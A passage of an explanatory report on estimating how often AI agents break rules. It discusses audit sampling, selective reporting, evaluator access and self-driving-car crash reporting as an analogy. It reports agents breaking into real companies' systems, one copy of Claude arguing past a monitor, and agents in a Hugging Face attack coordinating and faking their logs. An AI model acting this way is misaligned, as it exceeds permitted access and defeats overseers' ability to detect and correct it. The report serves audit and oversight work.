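An unchecked record contributes the sum of this product over the possible values of X. The first factor is a logistic model whose parameters β include the effect the auditor wants to estimate. The second describes the recording errors. Sieve maximum likelihood approximates this second factor with a flexible function that can become more detailed as the sample grows, so the analyst doesn't have to choose a formula for it. *sleev* (Xiong, Lotspeich and colleagues, 2025) provides software that does this and can also handle errors in the outcome, such as a classifier's. *Optimal multiwave validation of secondary use data with outcome and exposure misclassification* (Lotspeich, Amorim and colleagues, 2023) shows how to choose which records to check when both X and the outcome may be recorded wrongly.

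The likelihood for errors in X makes two assumptions. The first is that the choice of records to check depends only on information available for every record. An auditor who draws the sample can guarantee this. The second is that the recorded value is a surrogate, meaning that it adds no information about the outcome once the true value is known.

Agents may well violate the surrogate assumption. In Anthropic's tests, the prompt told Claude that it had no internet access, and Claude then treated real companies' systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that Claude might have behaved differently if the prompt had disclosed internet access. If so, runs with undeclared access are riskier than runs with declared access, and an analyst who assumes they are alike will misestimate the effect of access.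 The analyst could let the violation rate depend on the recorded setting as well as the true one, but would have to check more records for the same precision.

### Anthropic's search for break-ins

Anthropic's search for break-ins posed a different problem because the events were extremely rare. The four known incidents involved seven runs among about 481 million transcripts, or roughly 1.5 in 100 million. The first stage of the September search flagged 9.2 million transcripts, 1.9% of the total, for signs such as public IP addresses and web addresses. An auditor using the Rogan–Gladen correction to get from 1.9% to the true rate would have to know the first stage's specificity to about eight decimal places.

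Claude avoided this problem by reviewing the flagged transcripts and removing false alarms, but this review could not recover incidents that the first stage had missed, and Claude could also miss some incidents in the transcripts it reviewed.

The earlier July search missed the fourth incident because its sampling frame, the list of all runs from which a sample is drawn, was incomplete. A sensitivity figure would not have shown this gap, and even a careful check of random logs from that list would not have found the incident. The September search covered far more, including training environments and many tests unrelated to hacking, but Anthropic does not describe it as a search of every transcript it holds.

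The September search found all four known incidents again, but this is limited evidence that it catches most incidents. A search that caught only half of all incidents would have a one-in-16 chance of catching all four. Anthropic also knew about these four when it designed the search, and incidents already known to a company are probably easier to find than the rest.

If there were K other incidents as severe as these and the search caught each with probability s, independently, the chance of missing them all would be (1 − s)^K. The largest K for which this chance is at least 5% is an upper limit at 95% confidence:

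| Sensitivity of the whole search | Most other incidents that could remain |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 10% | 28 |
| 1% | 298 |

An outsider cannot tell which row of the table applies. The first stage may have missed very little, because a break-in over the internet normally leaves an address in the log. The second stage is more worrying, because Claude had to judge transcripts in which another copy of Claude might be arguing that nothing real was at stake. That argument misled one of Anthropic's monitors, but it did not mislead the review in this search, which found the Mythos 5 incident. Misses may also not be independent. If some kind of incident reliably misleads the reviewer, the search would miss every case of it, and the limits in the table would be too low.

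### How much a clean sample rules out

A random sample of the unflagged transcripts would give an upper limit without a guess about the first stage's sensitivity. If a share r of the unflagged transcripts contained an incident, the chance that n random ones were all clean would be (1 − r)^n. This falls to 5% when r is about 3/n (the rule of three).

If Anthropic had checked a random 30,000 of the roughly 471.8 million unflagged transcripts and found them all clean, r could still be as high as 0.01% at 95% confidence, leaving up to about 47,000 incidents. That is the worst case for someone who knows nothing about the filter, not a likely number. But ruling out more than 100 incidents this way would take about 14 million clean transcripts, more than Claude reviewed in the whole search. If human or automated reviewers caught only 80% of the incidents in the sample, the limit from 30,000 clean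 transcripts would rise to about 59,000 incidents.

Sampling is far more informative for the 9.2 million transcripts that the first stage flagged, nearly all of which Claude then cleared. If a sample of 30,000 of these contained no incidents, the number missed would be at most about 900. Lowering that limit to 100 would take a clean sample of about 270,000. An auditor who trusts the search for internet addresses should therefore spend most of their effort checking Claude's review.

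Anthropic reports no random sample of either group. An outsider can conclude from its account that at least seven runs in four incidents ended in unauthorised access to real systems, but can set an upper limit only by guessing how sensitive the search was. METR could supply part of what is missing, because its agreement to investigate the incidents gives it access to transcripts from outside the period when they occurred.

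## What if the developer chooses what to count and publish?

A developer decides which transcripts to search, what counts as an incident and which results to publish, and it can make these choices after seeing the results. Whether a figure is published then depends on the figure itself, and the error usually makes the system look safer. Each published number may also be accurate and come from complete logs, so a check for missing records would find nothing wrong. When logs are lost by accident, for example because of a storage quota, the violation rate can be pushed up or down, and an auditor who knows how the logging system works can often tell which.

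### The lowest of ten rates

Suppose the invented developer has ten versions of its agent, and every version breaks a rule in 2.9% of runs. The developer tests each version on 1,000 runs and publishes the lowest rate. The number of violations in a test averages 29, with a standard deviation of 5.3. The lowest of the ten counts averages about 21, which is about 1.5 standard deviations lower, so the published rate averages about 2.1%. An auditor who saw 21 violations in 1,000 runs and didn't account for the selection would report a 95% interval of 1.2% to 3.0%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate only about 61% of the time.

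An auditor who knows how many tests there were can correct this with the likelihood. The lowest of K results is 21 or more only if all K of them are, so

P(lowest is 21) = P(a test has 21 or more)^K − P(a test has 22 or more)^K.

Both probabilities on the right depend on the true violation rate, and the auditor looks for the rate that makes the difference largest.

| Number of tests | Violation rate that fits best | Probability of a lowest count of 21 at that rate |
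|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1% | 9% |
| 3 | 2.5% | 12% |
| 10 | 2.8% | 15% |
| 100 | 3.4% | 20% |

With ten tests the estimate is 2.8%, close to the truth. If the developer doesn't disclose the number of tests, K, the auditor can't choose a row. Treating K as another unknown doesn't help, because the probabilities in the last column keep rising with K. Maximum likelihood would give a very large number of tests and an implausibly high violation rate.

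Larger tests reduce this bias because chance affects the measured rates less. With 100,000 runs per version, the lowest rate would be about 0.08 percentage points too low on average. The developer could also retest the chosen version on new runs and publish that result, which would average 2.9%. If the versions really differed, the lowest rate would reflect both luck and a better agent, and the retest would remove only the effect of luck.

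Neither remedy works if the developer chooses what to count. The developer could publish the 1% rate for short runs alone and describe it as the rate on typical tasks. More runs would only make that 1% more precise.

Analysts can also select results by checking some answers more carefully than others. In the staff survey that METR criticised, Anthropic asked 16 people whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Five of them chose something other than the lowest-risk answer. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, Anthropic followed up with those five and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR saw no sign that the company had strongly pressured them, though it received only summaries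 of the conversations. But if any of the other 11 had misread the question and underestimated the risk, following up with only those five would not have found the mistake.

### Drug trials and leaderboards

The best measurements of selective reporting come from medicine, because drug companies have to tell regulators about trials they may never publish. In a 2008 study, Erick Turner and colleagues compared the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) verdict on each of 74 antidepressant trials with what appeared in journals. The trials, which companies had registered with the agency, covered 12 drugs and 12,564 patients.

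| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

Journals published 51 antidepressant trials, of which 48 (94%) appeared positive. In the FDA's files, which included unpublished trials, 51% were positive. The drugs' average effect was 32% larger in the journals than in the files. Leaving trials out explains only part of this, since 11 trials with disappointing results appeared in journals as successes. An auditor who knew the number of trials, but not which measure each one was designed to test, would have missed those 11.

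In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues reported that the voting site Chatbot Arena let some companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they released. They counted 27 versions that Meta tested privately before releasing Llama 4. To show how much luck affected scores, they submitted two identical copies of one model, which received scores 17 points apart. In their simulation, picking the best of ten versions raised a company's score by about 100 points.

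The site's operators replied that the versions in this simulation differed in quality, so much of the gain came from choosing a better model, which is a legitimate reason to test several. They also said that private testing was an announced policy open to all developers, and that new votes after a model's release would soon reduce any error due to luck. The reply is convincing about the 100 points, but choosing the highest score can still exaggerate a model's quality when the scores are based on few votes. If 27 identical versions had scores with a standard error of ten points each, the highest would be about 20 points too high on average. If the company released that version and it received ten times as many new votes, its score based on all the votes would be only about two points too high.

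### Estimating the rule of selection

The FDA's files gave Turner and colleagues a full list of trials. Without such a list, researchers can sometimes estimate how selection works from the published results. Isaiah Andrews and Maximilian Kasy set out a method for this in 2019. Let z be a study's estimate divided by its standard error, and let p(z) be the chance that a study with that result gets published. If the true effect is μ standard errors, published results have the density

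p(z) × φ(z − μ) ÷ (average of p(z) over all studies, published or not),

where φ is the bell curve. This is a likelihood, so once p is known, an analyst can use it to correct the published estimates.

Suppose the true effect is one standard error and journals are 30 times as likely to publish a statistically significant result as an insignificant one. Then 17% of all studies would have a significant result, but 86% of published studies would. The average published estimate would be about 2.2 times the true effect.

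Andrews and Kasy gave two ways to estimate p. The first compares original studies with their replications. If journals published everything, original studies and equally precise replications would be equally likely to find the larger effect, so if the originals tend to find larger effects, that shows selection. The second compares many studies of differing precision, on the assumption that precision is unrelated to the size of the true effect. Imprecise studies need larger estimates to reach significance, so if they consistently report larger effects, selection is the likely reason. Using replications of laboratory experiments in economics and psychology, Andrews and Kasy estimated that significant results were over 30 times as likely to be published as insignificant ones.

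This comparison isn't possible with a single safety report, which may contain only one violation rate, with no replication and no other studies under the same selection rule. The selection rule is also different. The developer publishes the lowest of several rates instead of every rate below some threshold, so the chance that 2.1% appears depends on the other results. An auditor with access to the models could rerun a few dozen published tests and see whether the new rates were consistently higher. This would measure the average amount of selection across those tests, if the developer had not changed the models since.

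### Would silence give a developer away?

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued in separate 1981 papers that nobody needs to estimate the selection, because customers will assume that a company hiding a result has a bad one. Suppose developers' violation rates are spread evenly between 0% and 10%. Every developer knows its own rate and can publish it or say nothing, but cannot lie. If customers assume that silent developers have the average rate, 5%, every developer below 5% will publish. The ones still silent then average 7.5%, so those between 5% and 7.5% gain by publishing too. This continues until only a developer with the worst possible rate, 10%, has no reason to publish.

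The argument depends on customers knowing that every developer has a figure. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that if some may not have one, developers with bad figures can stay silent. Suppose that 75 of 100 developers have measured their violation rate and 25 have not, and that a developer cannot prove it has no figure. The 50 with rates below 6.7% will publish, while the 25 with higher rates will stay silent because customers cannot tell them from the 25 that never measured. The 50 silent developers average 6.7%, so one with a rate of 8% looks better if it says nothing. Even if 99% of developers had measured their rates, those above about 9.1% would still stay silent.

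Robert Verrecchia pointed out in 1983 that disclosing information can also harm whoever discloses it. If publishing a figure also reveals a trade secret, and the developer dislikes this as much as having a rate one percentage point higher, developers whose rate is above 8% will stay silent even when everyone knows they have measured it. Customers may also be too trusting when a developer publishes nothing. In laboratory experiments by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, people who received no figure guessed too favourably about the one the other player was withholding.

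AI safety reports are closer to Dye's case than to Grossman and Milgrom's. Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* reported that OpenAI opened a public page of safety test results in 2025 but calls the data only a "snapshot". Readers therefore can't infer anything from the absence of a particular test. Cotra writes that no company makes public claims covering all the important questions about losing control of AI. Without an agreed list of questions, outsiders may not notice that an answer is missing. The developer with ten versions did publish a rate, so its customers would become suspicious only if they guessed that the other nine tests existed.

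### Vetoes and silent exits

Outside evaluators can learn what a company has measured, but their agreements may limit what they can tell the public. METR reviewed Anthropic's February report under a nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic could redact sensitive information or veto publication, but it did neither. METR attributed the veto power to the review process still being a pilot, and said it wanted future agreements to allow only redactions.

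A veto is a stronger form of selection than redaction, because the company decides after reading the conclusion. But throughout the process, Anthropic let METR say publicly that it was reviewing the report. If the review had never appeared, outsiders would have known that something was missing and could have drawn their own conclusions, much as Grossman and Milgrom's argument requires.

METR's exercise with four companies in early 2026 had almost the opposite terms. The companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR called this a meaningful improvement over earlier arrangements. However, any participant could leave silently until it approved the use of its non-public information. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI stayed, but readers cannot tell whether any other company started and withdrew.

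The difference matters if such reviews become common. Suppose evaluators conduct 100 reviews, 20 of which find a serious problem, and companies suppress ten of those 20. The public sees ten serious problems in 90 reviews, or 11%. If readers know that ten reviews are missing, they can work out that the true share is between 10% and 20%. If companies can withdraw without disclosing it, readers don't know how many reviews there were, so they can't set an upper bound below 100%.

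### The dispute over publication rights

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI made a similar promise days later. The following month, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators working on their premises could take proprietary information to rivals. They had discussed having staff watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at more than one company at a time.

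According to Stan's *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, while firms new to the work need its approval for their reports until they are familiar with its models. OpenAI denied seeking a veto over entire reports. It said it normally removes confidential details and that evaluators are free to disclose any large cuts.

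Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access" and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic said it could not publish everything itself because some information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, was commercially sensitive.

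These harms are real, and a rule that withheld all training details, whatever they showed, would not bias the published findings towards safety as a veto can. But the same facts can be both commercially valuable and important to a safety assessment. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions. METR's figure of 1.97 for how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research, for example, would interest a competitor as much as an auditor. If a company redacts such a figure, outsiders cannot tell whether it is protecting a secret or hiding a bad result.

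### Limits on scope

A company can also influence a review by deciding what it covers. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI limited the scope to the period from 26 June to 13 July 2026. METR reported that this left out earlier incidents during training and the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to fix the problems were also out of scope. METR's findings may be correct for the period it studied, but using them to judge how often OpenAI's agents misbehave requires assuming that the excluded periods were similar.

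On 16 November, OpenAI announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), let METR set its own priorities within that run and sample saved versions of the model, records of its behaviour and monitoring data. OpenAI chose the run, but outsiders can understand the criterion "largest", and it does not obviously depend on how the model behaved. The results will still provide little evidence about smaller runs.

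Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that it will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but cannot publish results about such models. OpenAI's board-level safety committee will receive the unredacted findings. The ban applies to good and bad results alike, but if OpenAI kept a model internal because it behaved badly, the ban would hide the results that outsiders most need.

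OpenAI also decides whether Transluce gets any further access it requests. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. Readers can then treat a refusal as information. The access is still much narrower than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought so, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

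### Saying whether redactions mattered

METR mainly handles redaction by telling readers whether the missing material would have changed its conclusions. In October 2025, METR (2025) compared redacted and unredacted drafts of an Anthropic report on sabotage risks and found the redactions justified on balance. Its 2026 reports on the four companies and on the Hugging Face attack each open with a summary statement about redactions. In the Hugging Face report, METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions".

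This statement is useful evidence because METR has read both versions. It is like having someone inspect the missing logs and report that they look much like the rest. However, it cannot cover material that the company never showed METR, and it concerns only METR's conclusions, while a reader may want to draw others. OpenAI removed some figures on the size of the transcripts to protect its intellectual property. It also limited the report to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with over 100 in METR's private version, so METR paraphrased others. Neither change necessarily affects the account of how the attack happened, but they leave less evidence for calculating a rate per action or judging the agents' motives from their own words.

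METR's need for continued access may also affect its judgement. In its report on the four companies, METR said that working relationships had influenced which redactions it challenged, and that it challenged relatively few. It had also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its assessment. During the Hugging Face investigation, METR knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. It stood by its conclusions in both cases. Because METR disclosed these pressures, readers can take them into account, but they cannot calculate how much difference the pressures made.

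Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models scheme against their developers, negotiated more detailed terms for its four-month pilot at OpenAI. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement. In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo says OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a claim, Apollo can say so, but readers may not learn what the claim was or whether it was true.

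## Has this been tried on an AI system in use?

The closest test so far has been with self-driving cars. California and the US government require the companies that run them to report certain events, so a company can't simply withhold its results from a bad quarter. Outsiders have used these reports to estimate how often the cars fail, without seeing the cars' logs. The companies still partly decide which events qualify for reporting.

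### What California makes companies report

California has let companies test self-driving cars on public roads since 2014, at first only with a driver on board who could take over. Each year the companies send the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) a list of disengagements, which are events where a car left autonomous mode because something went wrong. The list gives the date, the place, the car and a description of the cause. The companies report distance only as each car's monthly total. Before December 2017 they reported disengagements as monthly totals too. In the year to November 2025, cars with testing permits covered more than nine million miles, according to the California DMV (2026).

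As of January 2025, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, a section of the California Code of Regulations, defined two kinds of disengagement, those where the car detects a failure of its own technology and those where "the safe operation of the vehicle requires" the test driver to take control immediately. Test drivers also take over out of caution or for convenience, so the company has to judge which takeovers were needed for safety. The California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* says the reports leave out testing on private roads, in other states and in simulation.

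### A failure rate from dated events and monthly miles

*Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021) analysed these reports for four companies, covering December 2017 to November 2019.

| Company | Cars | Miles | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Fitted rate, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 123 | 2,710,000 | 224 | 0.08 | 0.1 to 0.05 |
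| Cruise | 304 | 1,279,000 | 154 | 0.12 | 0.2 to 0.05 |
| Pony AI | 23 | 191,000 | 43 | 0.23 | 10 to 0.1 |
| Zoox | 32 | 98,000 | 58 | 0.59 | 0.6 throughout |

The same car can disengage many times, so a model of the time to the first event would waste most of the data. Hong and colleagues used a recurrent-event model, in which the expected number of disengagements for car i on day t is

λ₀(t) × xᵢ(t).

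Here xᵢ(t) is the distance the car drove that day, in thousands of miles, and λ₀(t) is the company's rate per thousand miles on that day. The reports don't give daily distances, so the researchers spread each month's miles evenly over its days. A car that drove 1,500 miles in a 30-day month counts as driving 50 miles every day.

This approximation does less harm than one might expect. Apart from a constant, the log-likelihood is

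sum of ln λ₀(t) over all disengagements − expected number of disengagements for the whole fleet.

The distance on the day of a disengagement adds only ln xᵢ(t), which doesn't contain λ₀, so it doesn't affect the estimate. Daily distances matter only in the second term. If λ₀ is constant within a month, that term depends only on the month's total, so spreading the miles evenly across the days doesn't change the estimate. It causes an error only if the rate and the daily distance both change during the month. This could have happened in Pony AI's first month, when its fitted rate fell by more than half.

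Hong and colleagues tried three standard formulas for λ₀ from software engineering. They also fitted a flexible curve for the cumulative number of disengagements per thousand daily miles. This curve is a weighted sum of smooth rising curves called splines, and the weights can't be negative, so it never falls. Otherwise the data determine its shape, much as they determine the baseline hazard in a Cox model. On a measure that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters, the flexible curve scored clearly better than the best formula for Waymo and Pony AI, and slightly better for Cruise. For Zoox, a constant rate scored slightly better.

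In simulations, the flexible curve gave less precise estimates than a correct formula, but when the formula was badly wrong, its error hardly shrank as the fleet grew. The flexible curve's 95% bands contained the truth too rarely for small fleets, and did so close to 95% of the time only for fleets of more than about 200 cars. Of the four companies, only Cruise had that many.

Pony AI's hundredfold improvement is also less impressive than it looks, because all the company's disengagements in the first 200 days came from two cars that drove about ten miles a day.

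Waymo's improvement was no longer clear in a second analysis. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, fitted a steady monthly trend to each company's totals from the same 479 disengagements. The variance of Waymo's monthly counts was about twice what the model predicted, so the standard errors should be about 1.4 times as large. With that correction, Waymo's rate could have been doing anything from falling by 5% a month to rising by 1%. The declines at Cruise (7% a month) and Pony AI (14%) remained clear, and Zoox's rate was flat. The earlier study had tested for differences between cars and found almost none, but that test would not detect a month in which the whole fleet moved to harder routes.

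### Which conclusions depend on the reporting rule

Suppose a company's test drivers take over 20 times in every 10,000 miles, and the company judges that half of these takeovers were needed for safety. It reports 10 disengagements per 10,000 miles. If it later judges that only a quarter were needed, its reported rate halves to 5, even though the cars drive as before. Waymo's fitted rate also halved. Nothing suggests that Waymo changed its standard, but readers could not tell from the reports if it had.

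A trend in one company's rate is therefore meaningful only if the company reports the same share of its takeovers each year. Readers don't need to know that share, because it cancels out when one year's rate is divided by another's. Comparing companies requires that they all report the same share and drive on similar roads. Zoox's rate was seven times Waymo's, but Zoox tested in downtown San Francisco, and the data don't include speed or type of street.

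People compare companies by disengagement rate anyway. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, used the 2025 reports to criticise a robotaxi service planned by Uber, Lucid and Nuro. Nuro had reported 244 disengagements in 157,561 miles, or about 1.5 per thousand miles. A company that reports every doubtful case will look worse than one that doesn't. Pan and colleagues also note that a disengagement count leaves out dangerous driving that did not lead anyone to take over.

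### Crashes that nobody reported to the police

Crashes are a more direct measure of danger. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes under its Standing General Order. At first, the order covered any physical contact. A third amendment, in force since 16 June 2025, set damage thresholds closer to those at which human drivers must report a crash to the police. The order still doesn't require companies to report how far their cars drive.

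Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% lower than the rate of 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas.

The human figure includes an adjustment, because drivers don't report every crash to the police. Waymo takes its size from a 2023 NHTSA study by Blincoe and colleagues, which combined police and insurance data with a national phone survey and estimated that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. If police records contain only 68% of crashes, dividing the recorded rate by 0.68 restores the rest, just as weighting makes up for missing logs. The recorded rate must therefore have been about 2.56. Other assumptions about the unreported share would give these results:

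| Share of human injury crashes unreported | Human rate per million miles | Waymo's rate is lower by |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.56 | 74% |
| 20% | 3.20 | 79% |
| 32% (Waymo's figure) | 3.77 | 82% |
| 50% | 5.13 | 87% |

The adjustment matters more for the number of crashes avoided. Waymo says its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Without the adjustment, the figure would be about 510.

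Waymo acknowledges that the unreported share may differ between cities and that it has no confidence interval for the 32%. Its published intervals therefore leave out this uncertainty. But its conclusion doesn't depend on the adjustment, because crashes in which an airbag opened, which were not adjusted, were also 82% rarer.

The choice of human drivers for comparison can affect Waymo's estimated advantage more than the adjustment for unreported crashes. Waymo weights human crash rates towards the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. In San Francisco this gives 4.56 injury crashes per million miles, or 6.71 after adjusting for unreported crashes. An independent study, discussed below, found only 1.27 in police records for the whole urban area. With that figure and the same 32% adjustment, Waymo's advantage in San Francisco would shrink from 90% to 64%. For Phoenix the two sources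 agree almost exactly. The weighting is the assumption that matters most in San Francisco, though it is reasonable because dense districts have more crashes.

### Trimming the cars' reports instead

The independent study came from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) removed minor crashes from the companies' reports instead of adjusting the human figures. They objected that the usual adjustment assumes the crashes people don't report are similar to the minor crashes companies do report.

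The researchers started with 1,692 federal records from 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates, which left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents that were not real crashes on public roads in autonomous mode, and two that had no usable description, which left 736. They read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had no expensive sensors or famous name. They answered yes or maybe for 159 (22%).

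Waymo's driverless cars had 372 of the 736 crashes, in about 50 million miles.

| Waymo crashes counted | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers (4.06) |
|---|---|---|
| All 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| The 64 judged "yes" or "maybe" | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| The 25 judged "yes" | 0.5 | 88% lower |

The raw federal reports would therefore make Waymo look much more dangerous than human drivers, only because Waymo has to report scrapes that people ignore. Teoh and colleagues use the middle row. Their judgments about which crashes a reasonable person would report were subjective. They estimated 17% of the 372 crashes, but the share would have to be more than half for Waymo to be no safer than human drivers.

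As a check, they looked at how often the federal record mentioned police involvement, and found it in 68% of the crashes judged "yes", 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the rest. They took this as a sign that their method, if anything, counted too many crashes against the cars. The percentages don't support that, because they work out to about 180 crashes with police involvement, slightly more than the 159 they counted. The police may come more readily when a robotaxi is involved, but this check can't establish that.

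Teoh and colleagues also note that 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty, so fewer people could be hurt. This makes injury rates look better, including Waymo's own 82% figure, although having fewer people at risk is also a real benefit. Nearly all the descriptions contained redactions, and companies had blacked out some entirely. The researchers consider their method unsustainable as fleets grow, because people have to read every description.

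Nobody can calculate a crash rate for companies that don't publish mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that files federal reports, but it can compare only the mix of crash types with that of human drivers. If intersection crashes make up a smaller share for the self-driving cars, the cars may have fewer of those crashes per mile, or they may have more crashes of other types. Waymo publishes cumulative mileage totals, so *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) had to interpolate between them to estimate the distance driven during its study period.

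### From cars to software agents

The recurrent-event model would work for language-model agents with little change. Pan and colleagues suggest replacing miles with hours of work or tool calls (the commands an agent issues to other software) and recording the software version with each event. They found no public records of agents in use that would allow this. Existing collections of incident reports don't record how much the agents were used.

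Choosing a measure of use is harder for agents than for cars. A mile is the same length for Waymo and for a human driver, and an odometer counts it. A run can last a minute or a day. Suppose the invented developer's short runs are on ten-minute tasks and its long runs on 160-minute tasks, as before. In the quarter when its agents improved but customers gave them more long tasks, the two obvious rates moved in opposite directions:

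| Violation rate | This quarter | Next quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Per 100 runs | 2.9 | 6.0 |
| Per 100 hours of tasks | 7.0 | 6.6 |

Both rates are correct, and a developer could publish whichever looked better. The rate per tool call would also halve if an update made agents issue two small commands where they used to issue one large one, with no other change in behaviour.

Other drivers, insurers and the police may also have their own records of a crash, so a company that hid a serious one would risk exposure. Teoh and colleagues could assume that no fatal crash was missing from the federal data because the press would have noticed it. But an agent that reads a file it was told not to open may leave no trace outside its log. Even when Claude models broke into real companies' systems, Anthropic found the incidents by searching its own transcripts. An auditor of agents therefore has no source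 outside the company equivalent to the phone survey and insurance data behind the 32%. There is also no public record of how often human employees break the same rules, so the auditor has no ready benchmark for an agent's violation rate.

Failures may also be much less independent among agents than among cars. Copies of one model tend to fail on the same things, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were exchanging messages. If violations came in bursts of 100, the standard error of the total would be ten times what the simple Poisson model gives. For Waymo's disengagements, the correction factor was only 1.4.

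## What would a developer have to share for the estimates to hold?

A developer holds nearly all the evidence about its agents, so the quality of an outside estimate depends on what the developer agrees to share. Most of what an auditor needs would fit in a spreadsheet and includes nothing that customers typed. The auditor also needs some way to check the spreadsheet against the runs.

### What to put in the spreadsheet

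The invented developer's table would have 52 rows, one for each combination of task length (two options), internet access (on or off) and week of the quarter (13). Most of the columns follow from the assumptions behind the earlier estimates.

| What to share | Why the auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| Number of runs and violations in each row | A rate alone gives no standard error and hides changes in the mix of tasks |
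| Runs still going, violations and stops in each hour, with the reason for each stop | In the earlier example, knowing the reasons narrowed the bounds from 4.6–52% to 6.3–17.5% |
| Number of runs without a readable log | The share missing sets the width of the bounds |
| Number of tests run, including unpublished ones | A result of 21 violations in 1,000 runs suggests a rate of 2.1% if it was the only test, but 2.8% if it was the lowest of ten |
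| Classifier labels compared with human readings, for each kind of task and each AI model | An error of one point in specificity can move the corrected rate by more than a point |
| Covariance matrix of any fitted coefficients | For the earlier curve, the standard error for long tasks was 0.16 with the matrix and 0.71 without it |

The developer should also define a run, a violation and a stop in writing before the quarter begins. If it later changes a definition, it can count one quarter under both the old and new definitions, so that readers can tell whether a difference comes from the definition or from the agents' behavior. California and New York require reports of individual incidents, so a developer would have to share nearly all of this voluntarily.

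People can read randomly chosen logs to measure how often the classifier misses ordinary violations. These readings are little help in judging how well it catches an agent that is trying to avoid detection, which requires a separate test. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found a number of new vulnerabilities.

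### A list of runs that the developer cannot edit

A developer could fill in all 52 rows correctly and still leave out a batch of runs. To detect the omission, the auditor needs a sampling frame controlled by someone other than the developer. For example, customers have their own copies of invoices, and a cloud provider records how much computing the developer used.

Invoices don't cover a developer's internal runs, where several of the worst incidents of 2026 took place. Compute records count hours of chip use instead of runs, and a developer with its own data centres controls those records too. The auditor can still compare totals. If the invoices cover 5% more tokens than the logs contain, some logs are missing or incomplete.

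The developer also has to keep the list where the agents can't alter it. Agents in the Hugging Face attack faked entries in some of their logs, and METR has since argued that companies should treat the tools that record AI activity as security-critical infrastructure.

The auditor should draw a random sample of runs only after the list is final. Otherwise the developer could edit the chosen logs or remove unfavorable runs from the list. Once the sample is drawn, the developer should have to produce each log within a short, fixed time.

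If 1% of the runs have no log, the chance that 300 random checks find at least one of them is 1 − 0.99^300, or 95%. If a smaller share is missing, it takes more checks to reach the same 95% chance.

| What is missing | Share of runs | Chance that 300 checks find a case | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every violation | 2.9% | Over 99.9% | 102 |
| An arbitrary batch of 10,000 runs | 1% | 95% | 300 |
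| A tenth of the violations | 0.29% | 58% | 1,030 |
| An arbitrary batch of 1,000 runs | 0.1% | 26% | 3,000 |

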